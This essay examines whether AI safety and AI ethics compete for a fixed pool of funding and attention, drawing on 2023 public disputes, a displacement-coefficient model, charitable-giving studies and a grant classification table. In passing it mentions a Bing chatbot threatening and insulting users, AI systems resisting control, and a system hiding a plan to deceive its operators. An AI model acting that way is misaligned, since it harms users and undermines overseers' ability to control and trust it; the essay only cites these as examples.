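# Money and Attention for AI Safety and AI Ethics: Do the Two Fields Compete for a Fixed Pool?

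## The two communities and the claim that one takes from the other

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety aims mainly to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including human extinction. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, rights and accountability, and with the harms of systems already in use, such as fraud detectors that flag innocent families or face-recognition cameras used by police. Both fields began to take their present form in about 2015, and people in each have accused the other of taking money and attention that their own work needed.

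The accusation that one field takes from the other assumes that society has a fixed pool of money and attention for the harms of AI, so whatever one field gains, the other must lose. But a scandal or a warning might also bring in donors, reporters and legislators who had never thought about the subject. The pool would then grow, and both fields could gain. Many people have asserted one view or the other, but few have supported it with figures.

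### Who the two communities are

AI safety centres on the worry that developers will build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make those systems do what people intend. Researchers call this problem alignment. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace the field's origins to alignment and to earlier writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system as capable as a person in every area) as a threat to human existence. The field now also includes technical work on governance and methods from safety engineering. Typical organisations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

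AI safety also has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where a dollar or a career does the most good, and to longtermism, a strand of that movement that gives great weight to people not yet born. The dispute over money is largely about donors who made fortunes in technology. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* named some of those who had funded the Berkeley institute, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum.

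AI ethics grew out of an older tradition of studying how algorithms affect society. According to Bo and colleagues, it grew faster once companies and governments began using AI and the harms became visible. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes typical concerns: policing that falls hardest on people of colour, hiring systems that mark down résumés with feminine wording, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The field's main academic conferences are FAccT and AIES. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, and the AI Now Institute in New York studies AI's social consequences. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after losing her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020, in a dispute over a paper on the biases of large language models. According to TIME, she says Google fired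 her, while Google says she resigned.

Many people work in both fields. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, they dropped the two labels as too coarse and sorted people by the kind of work they did: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying systems together with the people around them), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two camps together, so the sample cannot show how common the overlap is in general. They also cite Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's classification of how researchers deal with the other side. Some confront it, some ignore it, some coexist with it but work separately, and some try to build bridges. The public quarrel comes mostly from those who confront the other side. People who work in both fields also make it harder to tally each field's funding, since a grant to one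 of them can count as a gain for either.

### The accusation

In her Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda in the field of artificial intelligence" and starting a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Shortly before, she had objected to the money involved, telling MIT Technology Review that effective altruists wanted to "pull billions of dollars" into AGI "while people are starving".

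The losers in that second remark are the world's poor, not AI ethics. Its sum is also imprecise, since the same article put Open Philanthropy's grants for risks from advanced AI at $260 million since its founding. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely fund that foundation. A 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives a larger figure. It argues that a group of current and former billionaires gave tens of billions of dollars to a bundle of futurist ideologies, and that this motivated much of the funding and research for creating AGI. That total covers far more than AI safety. One of the billionaires is the investor Marc Andreessen, who in June 2023 called the position of the existential-risk camp "non-scientific". These problems with the figures don't refute Gebru's argument about a few rich people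 deciding what researchers study, because doing that in a small field takes much less than billions.

In 2023 the argument turned to attention. In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

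Critics objected to both. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that the March letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, said in June that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation had to solve. Meyer (2023) heard her speak in Berlin that month and reported in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* that she thought attention was being drawn away from bias, disinformation, and phone-scanning that bypasses the encryption of private messages. Deborah Raji, who studies the auditing of algorithms, said the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working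 on today". An editorial in Nature made much the same argument. In October Buolamwini extended the criticism to resources, saying that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

These statements agree more on the verb than on how talk of extinction takes anything from work on biased software. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) explains it by contrast, since privacy and misinformation look trivial to a reader who has annihilation in mind. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest argument, which is about capacity, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (July 2023). They point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, that academics have limited bandwidth and that funding has to go to whatever people name as a priority. Attention is finite too, and people take cues from one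 another about where to direct it, so a society tends to focus on one thing at a time. Richards and colleagues also worry that a rule written with superintelligence in mind, such as a limit on the open release of models, could get in the way of other rules meant to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. AI ethics could lose in that way even while its budget grew.

Two points in the essay weaken the claim that AI safety and AI ethics compete for a fixed pool of attention. Richards and colleagues grant that discussion of rogue AI may draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, which could begin to expand the pool. They also list climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the neglected matters, so even if attention is finite, AI safety may draw it from those issues rather than from AI ethics.

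People in the technology industry made the accusation too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out nearer problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose essay is described above, is a vice president at Google. This complicates the suspicion, held by many of the accusers, that extinction talk serves the industry by steering regulators away from present harms. An essay in Scientific American, for example, accused corporate labs of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Some executives signed the May statement and others complained of the distraction, so the industry had no single position.

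### The replies, and a complaint from the other side

The most common reply is that the concerns can coexist. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, compared the dispute to geothermal engineers being angry at carbon-capture scientists. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the choice between present and future harms is a false dichotomy because the two have common causes. They had both volunteered on the May statement, so they were defending their own work.

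One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Their example is an algorithm meant to allocate health care by need, which used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, a present harm with the same structure as an alignment failure. The other cause is competitive pressure with little accountability, which they see in Microsoft's hurried release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users. They think independent audits and public oversight of computing power would serve both fields. They also want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its social effects, so that neither field's growth would take money from the other.

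The argument shows that a single project can benefit both safety and ethics, but not that a foundation officer with one grant left, or a senator with one hearing left to schedule, will choose such a project. Goodwill between the two communities was also uneven at times. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, said that the ethics researchers ought to be natural allies and that Gebru should have as much support as possible, while noting that she had publicly dismissed longtermism and effective altruism as "bullshit".

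Other replies criticised Nature's editorial. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), objected that the journal had dismissed the concern about AGI without engaging with it. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) observed that the question of existential risk had recently reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and that critics now wanted to push it aside in favour of immediate risks. Here the charge of crowding out runs the other way, since an editorial that tells people to stop talking about one danger is competing for the time they spend on it.

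People in AI safety also have an older grievance, that work labeled "ethics" absorbed the attention of companies and officials before either would listen to warnings of catastrophe. The chronology gives this some support. Google had an ethical-AI team by 2020. In June 2023, the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, published in Tech Policy Press, described the European Union's proposed AI law as dealing with copyright, privacy and bans on certain uses, particularly in policing. Burrell drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the people who build the technology started to warn of extinction just as present harms were at last getting scrutiny.

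Ethics came first, but it took something from safety only if companies and legislators had been ready to act on catastrophic risk and then didn't because ethics had used up their patience. Ethics staff also had little security inside companies. Gebru lost her position, and the law professor Ryan Calo noted in Undark in 2023 that investors had recently rewarded technology firms for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff.

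### Money, attention and status

Calo's essay also makes three different claims within a few paragraphs: that money is finite, that attention is finite, and that playing up the risk of extinction "only elevates the status of the people closest to AI". Most of the statements above mix at least two of these. The claims need to be separated because each could be true while the others are false.

Calo expects the measures against extinction to amount to some vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, "a pittance" beside the cost of repairing the harm AI already does. If so, AI safety would take little from anyone's grant budget. The money at stake would be what companies avoid spending on repairs while the public's attention is elsewhere. A comparison of grants would miss this, because it would detect only the more obvious kind of competition, in which a foundation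 pays for a study of runaway AI and turns down a study of biased hiring software.

Attention means news space, the public's interest, and the working hours of officials and legislators. It often comes before money but may not lead to any. For example, a newspaper can run stories on extinction for a month without any donor changing plans. Resource competition includes rivalry over both money and attention, and the total amount of each can in principle grow.

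Status differs from money and coverage because it is a matter of rank. Two bakeries on the same street can both sell more bread as more people move in, but only one can be the best on the street. If people start to say that the newcomer is the best, the older shop has lost something real, even if its sales are at a record high. AI safety and AI ethics compete for status in this way, over which field the world treats as the leading authority on the harms of AI. This competition could continue to hurt them even if both had more money and coverage than ever.

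Several of the 2023 exchanges are better read as disputes about rank than about resources. When Hinton left Google that May, he placed his own worry above the concerns Gebru had raised there, and Whittaker answered him in Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. No grant or press coverage depended on the answer. In Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, said that letters from technology leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The editorial asked that consultations such as the coming British summit invite researchers who study the harms of AI and people from the communities at risk. A seat at a summit is partly a resource, since it gives access to a minister, and partly a mark of rank. But rank becomes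 scarce only when both fields appear on one list. A civil-rights lawyer and a computer scientist can each have their own idea of the leading expert without anyone losing by it, until a government draws up a single guest list for "AI risk".

### What evidence would bear on each claim

The evidence about money is in grant records, by funder and by year. If the claim is true, ethics grants fell when safety grants rose, or grew more slowly than they otherwise would have. Slower growth of this kind is much harder to detect than a fall. Amounts matter more than percentages, because a field's share of the total can shrink while its income rises. The donor's identity also matters. Tallinn's gifts to the Berkeley institute took nothing from the Algorithmic Justice League unless he would otherwise have given to the League, or his example drew away someone who would have. Funders who give to both fields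 are the most informative, since they can move money directly from one to the other.

The claim about attention can be checked against dated events. If the statement of 30 May 2023 displaced concern about present harms, there should have been fewer news stories, hearings and bills about bias or surveillance afterwards than expected given the general surge of interest in AI. TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* reports that she joined President Biden for a closed-door roundtable that June, which is weak evidence against displacement. Experimenters can test the contrast mechanism more directly by showing people warnings of extinction and then asking how much they care about present harms.

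Neither kind of record can settle the claim about status. Ethics researchers might have gone from being the leading authority to the second even if both fields' budgets had doubled, and a field's reputation can improve while it loses money. The evidence would have to come from lists of the people governments invited and newspapers quoted as experts on the dangers of AI, and from asking officials and reporters whose judgement they would accept when the two fields disagree.

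## What a fixed pool and an expanding pool each predict

Let S be the money AI safety receives in a year, E the money AI ethics receives, and B the total of the two. By definition, E = B − S. The disagreement over a fixed pool is about what happens to B when S rises.

Displacement is a loss to one field caused by a gain to the other. The displacement coefficient is the change in one field's money caused by one extra dollar for the other. If the pool is fixed, the total, B, doesn't change with safety money, S, so every extra dollar for safety comes out of ethics and the coefficient is −1. If the total does change, the coefficient is dB/dS − 1, where dB/dS is the amount the total grows for each extra dollar of safety money. For example, if the total grows by 60 cents, ethics loses 40 cents and the coefficient is −0.4. If it grows by a dollar, ethics neither gains nor loses and the coefficient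 is 0. If it grows by $1.25, ethics gains 25 cents, which economists call a spillover.

So ethics can lose funding even if the pool expands. People who say both fields can grow together need the stronger claim that the total grows by at least a dollar for every dollar safety gains.

The coefficient can also differ by direction. An extra dollar for safety might cost ethics 40 cents while an extra dollar for ethics costs safety nothing, or the other way round. The complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms is therefore a separate claim from the older complaint that ethics used up everyone's patience. The same method applies to attention, measured in front-page stories or hours of committee time instead of dollars.

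### A worked example

In an invented example, safety receives 20 and ethics 80 in the first year, for a total of 100. A few years later, safety receives 60 and ethics 90, for a total of 150.

| | Safety | Ethics | Total | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| After | 60 | 90 | 150 | 60% |

Ethics funding rose by 10, but its share of the total fell by 20 percentage points. An ethics researcher who complains of losing ground and a safety researcher who replies that ethics has never had more money are both reading the table correctly. Because safety funding tripled, ethics funding would also have had to triple, to 240, to keep its 80% share. When a small field grows faster than a larger one, the larger field's share falls, whether or not the smaller field took money that would otherwise have gone to the larger one.

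Dividing the change in ethics money by the change in safety money gives +10/+40, or 0.25, but this is a spillover of 25 cents on the dollar only if nothing except safety's growth affected ethics money in the meantime. The coefficient measures a causal effect, so estimating it requires comparing the 90 that ethics received with the amount it would have received if safety had stayed at 20. Nobody can observe that second amount, and the answer depends heavily on it.

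| Ethics money if safety had stayed at 20 | Effect of safety's extra 40 | Displacement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +40 | +1 |
| 80 | +10 | +0.25 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 130 | −40 | −1 |

In the last row, if ethics would have reached 130 on its own, the total would have been 150 with or without safety's growth. In that case, something else enlarged the pool, and safety's extra 40 came entirely from ethics. A rising total therefore doesn't refute the fixed-pool view, because something other than safety's growth may have raised it.

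A popular chatbot, a stock-market boom that enriches technology donors, or a change of government could affect both fields at once. Meyer and Imig argue in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that the political environment always affects interest groups, and that researchers should study the whole set of groups with a common agenda instead of one group at a time. If AI safety and AI ethics belong to one such set, their budgets will tend to rise and fall together, and a simple comparison of the two will understate displacement.

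The coefficient also averages over donors who behave differently. Suppose 30 of safety's extra 40 came from a new donor who had never considered ethics, and the other 10 came from a foundation that cut its ethics programme to fund a safety one. Ethics lost 10 because of safety's gain of 40, so the coefficient is −0.25, even though the foundation took a dollar from ethics for every dollar it gave to safety. Ethics still ends at 90 if other donors added 20. Money from funders like this foundation, who give to both fields, makes up the donor overlap.

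### Why the total might be fixed

The best-known argument for a limit is about attention. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed in 1988 that social problems compete for places in public arenas such as the news media, and that each arena has a finite carrying capacity. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. A problem that does well in one arena also tends to grow in the others. The model thus explains rapid growth as well as limits, but growth must eventually stop, and a new problem usually has to displace another.

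The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned this into an explicit zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, the process by which some issues come to matter to the public and to government. He described limits on the media, the public and government. A network newscast at the time ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times carried seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had added much more news, but he saw little evidence that they had added issues, and the audience had no more time than before. When surveys let people name as many important issues as they like, they name at most four or five on average. Politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time, and Zhu thought competition for the government budget was zero-sum by definition.

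Zhu's account of interest groups comes closest to the quarrel between safety and ethics. When one group succeeds, people with similar interests set up their own groups, which then compete with it for the same supporters. Opponents organise too, and the two sides largely cancel each other's efforts. In Zhu's view, supporters were already giving as much as they would by the early 1990s, so each new group grew at the expense of an older one.

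Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the New York Times and on three network newscasts for 48 weeks, and matched them with 16 national polls that asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. His model treats each week's change in concern about an issue as a balance of two flows:

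change in concern about A = b × (coverage of A × concern about rival issues) − c × (coverage of rival issues × concern about A)

Coverage and concern on the right-hand side are from the previous week. The first term is recruitment, in which stories about the deficit lead people who were worried about war to worry about the deficit instead, and the second is defection. If attention is zero-sum, the recruitment coefficient should be positive for every pair of issues.

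News about the deficit and news about the war each drew people away from the other issue, with an effect of about 0.5 in each direction. War news did this after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as the allied build-up grew, and deficit news did it around the government shutdown that October. But stories about the deficit or the war made people *more* worried about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about the economic damage. Recession stories drew people away from the other two issues only weakly, and those effects were not statistically significant.

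Zhu counted four of the six relationships as support for the zero-sum rule, but two of those four are the weak ones. The test assumed that the three issues competed only with each other, though they made up only about 40% of poll answers. Some of the competition may also come from the poll question, because asking for the single most important problem largely forces one answer to gain at another's expense.

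The exceptions matter more for AI than the rule. Zhu mentions a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. Those topics are related, as the war and the recession were once reporters had linked them. A reporter who writes about extinction risk from AI may well add a paragraph on biased software, and the story then draws attention to both fields.

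Carrying capacity also limits all public issues together, so AI safety may draw attention from climate change or inflation without reducing attention to AI ethics. A fixed pool for AI would require a narrower limit, such as an editor who wants one AI story a day, a summit with one panel on AI risk, or a foundation with one budget line for technology and society. Such limits certainly exist, but they come and go, and we need records rather than theory to show how much of the total money and attention is subject to them.

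For money, the corresponding idea is mental accounting. Someone who sets aside a certain amount for charity each year, separately from other household money, has to take a gift to a new cause from the old ones. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed*, note that donations in the United States have stayed fairly constant relative to income over time, which is consistent with such budgets. A foundation whose board has approved next year's grants is in the same position, at least until the board meets again.

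### Why the total might grow

Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies populations of organisations, predicts that organisations of a new kind will at first help one another grow and later compete more than they help. When the kind is new, outsiders don't know what it is for. Donors have no category for it, students see no career in it and officials ignore it. Each new organisation makes the rest look more normal, an effect organisational ecologists call legitimation. This effect levels off as the kind becomes familiar, but each arrival continues to increase competition for staff and donors, so after some point new arrivals hurt the existing organisations more than they help them.

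For AI harms, this means the displacement coefficient may change with the number of organisations. It could be positive with ten organisations and negative with several hundred, so both camps could be right about different years. The interest groups Zhu studied followed roughly this course, growing rapidly at first and then competing with similar groups.

The theory applies only if donors see safety and ethics as one kind of organisation. If a donor classes one as science and the other as civil rights, the growth of either does little to make the other look normal or to crowd it out, so the coefficient would stay near 0.

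Conflict is a second way the total can grow. In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, the sociologist Herbert Haines asked whether Black radicals had helped or harmed the moderate civil-rights organisations. Many people assumed that militants had harmed them by frightening off white supporters. Haines called the consequences for moderates, good or bad, "radical flank effects", and measured them by outside gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government.

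Mary Nell Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, describes the data in Haines's book. Haines ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and compared their outside income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality, the next most radical group. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' income by making them the acceptable alternative. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite him among several scholars who reached similar conclusions about Black Power and public support for nonviolent, integrationist groups.

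The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Morgan reports that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing, and that the book leaves out the income of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although its argument relies on both as the frightening alternative. As in the worked example, there are other possible causes. Much else happened between 1957 and 1970 besides the rise of militancy, and the moderates might have raised as much money, or more, without it. Two organisations also lost income while the movement's total grew, perhaps because donors moved their money to moderates, or perhaps because donors disliked what SNCC had become.

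It is also unclear which AI field would be the radical flank. Morgan notes Haines's point that radicalism is relative, and that many people had once thought the moderates radical. A senator who has just heard a prediction of human extinction may find an audit of hiring software modest by comparison. A technology executive facing discrimination lawsuits may prefer to fund research on a danger that is still years away.

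### Tests on charitable giving

Economists have tested for displacement in charitable giving, where the data are much better. They look for a shock that raises giving to one cause for reasons unrelated to anything else donors care about, which provides the comparison missing from the worked example.

Deryugina and Marx studied how people's charitable giving changed after tornadoes. A tornado strikes with little warning, kills people along a narrow track and leaves the rest of the state physically untouched. Between 2002 and 2017, the contiguous United States had 327 deadly tornadoes, which on average each killed four people and destroyed over $50 million of property. Deryugina and Marx combined the tornadoes' paths with tax records of charitable deductions by ZIP code, and looked at people who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the track. Those people had a new reason to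 give but no damage of their own to pay for. The economists compared each area's giving with its giving in other years and with giving in other areas, and allowed for local trends.

Each death raised donations from these households by $2.21 million, with a standard error of $1.09 million, so the plausible range runs from almost nothing to more than $4 million. If people had only moved money between causes, total giving would not have changed, so Deryugina and Marx rule out a fixed supply of donations.

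A rise in the total rules out a coefficient of −1, but not one of −0.4. To test for partial substitution, Deryugina and Marx used the accounts that charities file. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado gained about $740,000 per death, with a standard error of $423,000, though the paper's introduction puts the gain at more than $1 million. Charities in the areas where the generous households lived showed no significant change, and the estimate was slightly positive. In the abstract of an earlier version, Deryugina and Marx rejected any substitution rate above 16%, which corresponds to a coefficient below −0.16. The later abstract omits this bound.

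The tax records could have missed some displacement. They do not identify the recipient of a gift, so they would not show that a family gave to tornado victims instead of sending its usual cheque to a university in another state. They also cover only the roughly 30% of households that itemise their deductions. These households tend to be well off, though they account for about 84% of individual giving. Poorer donors may have stricter budgets.

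*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) tracks donations made through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation in Britain. Donors pay money into an account, can't take it out again, and tell the foundation which charities to pay, so the records show where each gift went. Their working paper describes records of 107,559 donors who made 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals, including ones for the Haiti earthquake and the war in Syria. The study compares donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations in ordinary weeks.

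The estimates below come from the appendix by Scharf and colleagues, converted from logarithms into approximate percentages.

| Weeks after the appeal | The thirteen aid charities | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | +380% | +11% |
| 5–9 | +54% | −6% |
| 10–14 | +12% | −4% |
| 15–19 | +4% | −3% |
| Whole 20 weeks | +71% | −1% |

Giving to other charities rose when an appeal began. Sarah Smith gave two reasons in the American Economic Association's interview *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022). Someone who already has a credit card out may as well make another gift, and an appeal reminds people of charity in general. She thought the reminder mattered more, because many of the extra gifts came on later days and people gave larger amounts. In the following weeks giving to other charities dropped below normal, and over the whole period the rise and fall cancelled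 out, because donors had brought forward gifts they would have made anyway. A researcher would have reported a spillover after stopping at five weeks, or displacement after looking only at weeks five to nine.

Scharf and colleagues conclude that appeals lift total giving and don't shift it away from other charities. But the margin of error on the −1% estimate for other charities matters, because they receive far more than the thirteen. The amounts printed beside the estimates, which look like ordinary daily receipts, are about £10,000 for the thirteen and at least £136,000 for the rest. On those figures, the whole lift equals only about 5% of what the others receive, and the margin of error for the others includes a fall of up to 4%. Full displacement is therefore unlikely, but other charities could still have lost most of what the thirteen gained. The best single estimate is that they lost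 roughly 15 pence for each extra pound given to the thirteen.

Other studies have found more substitution. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes*, found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while donations to American politicians fell by 18.8%. Some of the missing political donations may have been delayed until after the six weeks, the reverse of the shift in timing seen in the British donations. If they were not, the result counts against the view that only similar causes compete. Many laboratory experiments also find that a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. Deryugina and Marx quote a review of the literature that called the evidence "decidedly mixed".

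On balance, the charity studies are evidence against a coefficient of −1 among ordinary donors, even fairly rich ones, but they are consistent with partial displacement. They are less informative about AI funding. After a tornado, people make thousands of small, quick decisions about giving, and most of those decisions are made by people with money to spare. In AI safety and AI ethics, a few foundations and very rich individuals could decide much of what the fields receive, and their programme budgets may run for years. One such funder can make displacement complete for every organisation that depends on it.

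### Rank stays scarce when money grows

None of this carries over to rank, because no donor can fund a second first place.

A few years later in the worked example, safety has grown from 60 to 120 and ethics from 90 to 100. Ethics has more money than ever, and if safety's growth caused the increase, the displacement coefficient is above zero. But safety is now the larger field. If ministers and reporters treat the larger field as the leading authority, ethics has lost that position. They may not, since a field with little money can have the best-known experts. Grant records could therefore completely disprove resource competition without disproving status competition.

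Several problems can sometimes hold top places in public attention at once. In *Celebrity status*, Hudson quotes a summary of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of problems, in which a few problems reach celebrity status, more hold some public attention, and most stay at the margins. Two AI problems could both reach celebrity status, as long as nobody has to choose between them.

Rank can also affect money later. A donor who is new to the subject will probably ask the best-known people for advice, and they will recommend work they admire. A field that drops to second in rank might see no change in its grants for two or three years and then receive less than the other field.

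Quarrels are poor evidence of competition for money, because they can help one side even when the hostility is sincere. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study by McCammon, Bergner and Arch of the Texas women's movement, in which conflict inside the movement helped the moderates, who could publicly distance themselves from the radicals and get political elites to listen to them. Hostility is better evidence when it can be compared with budgets. If safety and ethics researchers are fighting over money, they should fight hardest where they apply to the same funders, and make peace when those funders have more to give. More money won't reduce the hostility if they are fighting over rank.

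| | Fixed pool | Expanding pool | Status competition, with either pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Each extra dollar for safety leaves ethics a dollar below where it would have been, even if ethics money is rising | Ethics receives at least as much as it would have without safety's growth; if the pool grows too slowly, it loses less than a dollar per dollar | Rank can change while both levels rise |
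| Shares | Ethics' share falls as safety grows | Ethics' share can fall just as far, so shares cannot separate the two pools | A falling share may accompany a loss of rank but does not prove one |
| Timing | Ethics grants shrink, or stop growing, when shared funders next set their budgets, and do not catch up later | Both fields gain in the early years; crowding may set in once there are many organisations | Disputes cluster around guest lists, hearings and appointments; any effect on money comes later |
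| Donor overlap | Losses are heaviest among funders who give to both fields | Funders who give to both raise both budgets, or new donors arrive | Rivalry does not depend on shared donors |
| Hostility | Strongest between organisations that apply to the same funders, and weaker when budgets grow | Little of it over money; public conflict may even help one side raise funds | Persists or grows while both fields get richer |

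## Why safety money and ethics money are hard to tell apart

To estimate how much funding for one field displaces funding for the other, researchers must first decide which field each grant belongs to. Foundations file grants under their own headings, such as "technology and society", and rarely record whether a project is about catastrophe or fairness. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list concerns that both communities may share, including privacy, manipulation, misinformation, job losses and the independent auditing of AI systems. A grant for work on any of these could count as safety money or ethics money.

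### Funder, recipient or activity

The quickest way to classify grants is by the funder's stated aim, because there are far fewer funders than grants. If a foundation funds AI work to prevent catastrophe, all its AI grants count as safety.

But funders often pay for work by people who don't share their aim. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that the foundation chooses grants for their likely effect on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and doesn't require recipients to be interested in the subject. The post lists 37 grants with at least a partial AI governance motive. One went in 2016 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Another, in 2019, paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which advises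 governments on matters such as technology competition between great powers. Both count as safety grants if they are classified by the funder's aim.

Open Philanthropy also estimated what share of each grant supported AI governance rather than the recipient's other work. It put the share above 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for 11. It called these figures guesses, and an outsider is unlikely to estimate the shares more accurately.

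Classifying by recipient means sorting grants by the kind of organisation that received them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's grant then counts as ethics money, while the grant to CSET, a security think tank, belongs to neither field. This works well for organisations with a single purpose, but not for those that work in both fields. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, runs one programme called Safety Critical AI and another called Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*.

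The third option is to classify a grant by the activity it pays for. This is closest to what the names of the fields mean, since both refer to the harm the work is supposed to prevent. But it relies on grant descriptions that are often one sentence long, and an unrestricted grant has no particular activity to classify. Some activities also serve both fields. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its answers, could expose a hiring system's bias against women or a more advanced system's hidden plan to deceive its operators. Work on power can also fall under either field. Campos and Schiff count concern about power and inequality as part of AI ethics, while the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin includes power concentration in its safety programme, alongside loss of control over AI.

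### Ten grants, classified three ways

Ten recent awards show how much the choice of method matters. Two come from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes awards of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they resist, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. RAND (2024) announced about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of general donors, for RAND and the testing organisation METR to evaluate advanced models before release. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform for charitable grants, lists $1.95 million from the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, to the International Association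 for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both fields.

Four more awards come from Humanity AI, a fund set up by ten foundations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, Partnership on AI and the Council on Foreign Relations, and $3 million for a project led by the research institute Data & Society on giving communities a say in AI. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports on 19 studies by labour economists. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announces the last award, the company's $5 million for independent research on users aged 13 to 17.

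| Grant | $ million | By funder's aim | By recipient | By activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 70 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Safety | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| RAND and METR | 38 | Unassigned | Unassigned | Safety |
| Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 1.95 | Safety | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Teenagers and AI | 5 | Unassigned | Unassigned | Ethics |
| AI and jobs | 3 | Unassigned | Unassigned | Ethics |
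| Data & Society | 3 | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| AI Now Institute | 0.5 | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| Partnership on AI | 0.5 | Ethics | Unassigned | Ethics |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 0.5 | Ethics | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| **Safety total** | | **140** | **70** | **108** |
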